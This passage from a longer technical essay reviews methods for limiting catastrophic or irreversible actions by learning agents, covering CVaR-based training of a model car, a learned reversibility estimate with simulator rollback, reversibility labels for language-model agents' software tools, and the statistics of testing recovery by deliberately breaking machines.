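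The treasure hunt shows that reducing the number of disasters can mean giving up too much reward. The risky option yields 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for a mean of 194, while the safe option yields 2. Both new planners choose the safe option. Few people would give up that much expected reward to avoid a loss of 10, and the planners' low catastrophe count looks impressive only because the designers called this loss a catastrophe.

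These disasters are also fairly common. On the cliff, the wind blows the agent off a dangerous square 2 percent of the time, so 10,000 simulated crossings would contain about 200 falls. The planners learned from between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the simulator included every danger. The results therefore show that planners can use information about the tail once they have it, but not how they would handle disasters too rare to sample.

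*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground while trying to limit crashes during training. Several neural networks each predict a distribution of returns, and RACER maximises the CVaR of the pooled prediction. If one network in ten predicts that a rollover is certain, the pooled prediction includes a 10 percent chance of one. The mean then falls only a little, but the CVaR at p = 0.1 becomes the return from a rollover. The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations, so the pooled tail reflects limited knowledge as well as chance. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the predictions become more certain.

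On the real course, RACER failed twice during training, compared with four times for an ordinary learner. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres a second, but two of the ordinary learner's did. RACER also reached 3.32 metres a second, compared with 2.92. The failure counts are too small to prove much, because if both learners were equally prone to failure, RACER would still have at most two of the six failures about a third of the time.

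The simulations give stronger evidence. On flat ground, RACER reduced the average number of rollovers from 287 to 69 and reached a higher final speed. Rollovers rose to 122 without the special treatment of ignorance and to 108 without the adjustable speed limit, so both contributed. With the level p at about 0.1, the car was faster and safer than one that ignored risk, but at 0.05 or below it became much slower.

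After a crash, someone could set the real car upright again, and the simulator reset the simulated ones. A rollover was therefore much like a failed start on the repairable machine. RACER learned to improve the tail of its outcomes in a setting where it could fail dozens of times and keep training. Stachowicz and Levine state that it doesn't provide the kind of safety guarantee a full-size self-driving car would need.

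### Back within K steps

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover relied on prior beliefs about its environment to judge whether it could return. A learner without such beliefs can try to estimate reversibility from experience. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, use a simple test. After each action, the learner checks whether it gets back to the state it was in within K steps. It records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it doesn't, and updates its reversibility estimate Φ for that state and action:

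Φ ← 0.99 · Φ + 0.01 · y.

It then subtracts a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ from the reward, so actions that seem irreversible become less attractive.

This test measures whether the agent did return, not whether it could have. An operator of the repairable machine might always start boldly, repair the machine if it breaks, and otherwise leave it running. With K = 2, the nine starts in ten that succeed count as irreversible, because the operator has no reason to go back. The failed starts count as reversible. Φ therefore settles at about 0.1, even though the operator can always undo the action. If repairs took three days, Φ would fall to zero.

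The opposite error, counting irreversible harm as reversible, is more dangerous. If the recorded state omits the river behind the factory, a machine that has poisoned the river and returned to the start passes the test. When someone else undoes an action, it can also look as if the agent could have undone it itself. In the cliff task that Sorstkins and colleagues use, an agent that steps over the edge loses 100 points and reappears at the start. Under the definition, a fall from the starting square is perfectly reversible, because one step later the agent is back where it was.

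The estimate also needs many trials. In the cliff task, Φ starts at 0.1 and takes about 219 trials to reach 0.9 for an action that always leads back. In a second task, where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, Φ starts at 0.8 and takes about 207 trials to fall to 0.1 for an action that never leads back. Such repetition is harmless in a simulator, but an agent gets only one trial of a truly irreversible action.

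Sorstkins and colleagues combine the estimate with a *rollback*, in which the simulator returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than the agent expected. They compared the parts over 100,000 episodes, starting from ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error.

| Learner | Falls per cliff episode | Illegal actions per taxi episode |
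|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.21 | 110.2 |
| With the reversibility estimate only | 2.38 | 111.8 |
| With rollback only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 0.07 |

The full method nearly eliminated the disasters, but the improvement came entirely from the rollback. The reversibility estimate on its own made the results slightly worse, which Sorstkins and colleagues attribute to frequent resets and to moves that leave the agent where it is. The agent may not have learned much from the rollback either. The simulator used it about 111 times per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that the ordinary learner took, which suggests that the agent kept trying bad actions and the simulator kept cancelling them.

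The experiment shows how useful a reliable undo is, but not that an agent can learn which actions have one. The best settings also depended on the task. The learner did best in the cliff task when it initially assumed that actions were irreversible, and in the taxi task when it initially assumed they were reversible. Whoever chose these starting values had to know in advance roughly how dangerous each task was.

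### Labels for actions on software

AI agents that work with software often don't have to discover reversibility by trial, because people who know the tools can label them in advance. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose four classes for agents built on language models:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. (The term usually has a wider meaning in computing.)
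- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and can delete it again.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no affordable remedy, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues want agents to cope with users who change their minds halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has booked a venue and invited the guests when the user decides to hold the event in another city. The agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Where it can, it reverses or compensates for what it has done from that point on, and then it makes a new plan. The agent can always erase the change of plan from its own memory, but dealing with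 what it has already done in the world is harder, and Zhai and colleagues argue that even a better planner could not remove that difficulty.

In the tests, agents planned events, arranged travel and published reports in 12 to 15 steps. Across 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this method produced results about as good as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the tools were simulated and came with correct labels. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can make good use of correct labels, but not how often labels on real tools are correct.

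The label "reversible" can be correct when an agent acts and wrong by the time it tries to undo the action. If an agent saves a copy of a shared file before overwriting it, restoring the copy immediately is an exact undo. If a colleague has edited the file since then, restoring the copy also erases that edit. Zhai and colleagues define reversibility by what happens when the inverse directly follows the action, so their definition doesn't cover what other people do in between. Similarly, a correction to an email works well if it arrives before anyone reads the first email, but much less well if the recipient has already paid an invoice because of the first email.

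Undoing a change can therefore destroy more work the longer one waits, since restoring the old copy erases every later edit. If edits arrive at a steady rate, the loss grows in proportion to the delay, which is too fast for value-stability. A fixed label can't express this, but a label with a time limit could, such as "reversible until someone else opens the file".

The classes also ignore the size of the harm, much as VaR does. A settled payment is irreversible whether it is for one dollar or a million. Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine tools for reading files and one for permanently deleting them has a share of 0.9, whether it uses the deletion tool once or a thousand times. Zhai and colleagues derive a minimum number of costly actions from this share, but the result holds only if the agent uses its tools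 about equally often.

### Breaking a machine on purpose

A tail estimate omits any disaster that never occurred in the sample, and an action labeled reversible may prove irreversible if nobody has tried to undo it. The same arithmetic applies to both. After 1,000 successful restorations of a file, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 0.3 percent. An unsampled disaster always makes the tail look better than it is, but a reversibility estimate can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. It can be too pessimistic when, as with the operator, nobody had a reason to go back, and that error loses reward without causing harm.

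One can often test recovery without waiting for an accident. Suppose a machine breaks on one bold start in a thousand, and one repair in ten fails. A permanent loss then occurs on average once in 10,000 starts, and an owner would have to watch about 30,000 starts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If she deliberately breaks 30 machines and tries to repair them, she has about a 96 percent chance of seeing a repair fail. She still needs to know how often breakdowns happen, but about 3,000 starts give her a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

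Tail estimates can also improve when the tester controls the conditions. Luo and Delage describe a method by Ido Greenberg and colleagues that samples dangerous situations more often, but it requires control over at least part of the environment's randomness. Pérez Mendoza and Godin collected their 3,000 extreme paths by simulating until they had enough, which takes about three million paths. Both approaches work only if someone has already built the danger into the simulator. A repair test needs less foresight, since an owner can check whether a broken machine restarts without knowing everything that might break it.

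A staged failure has to resemble the real one to show whether a system can recover. A machine that someone switched off may restart easily when one with a burnt-out motor wouldn't. Each failed repair leaves a machine permanently broken, so the owner needs spares or a good copy to test on. Software is easy to copy, so an agent's designers can practise restoring files as often as they like. But a copy of the system usually has no colleagues editing the files and nobody reading the messages, and those people's actions can make a reversible action irreversible.
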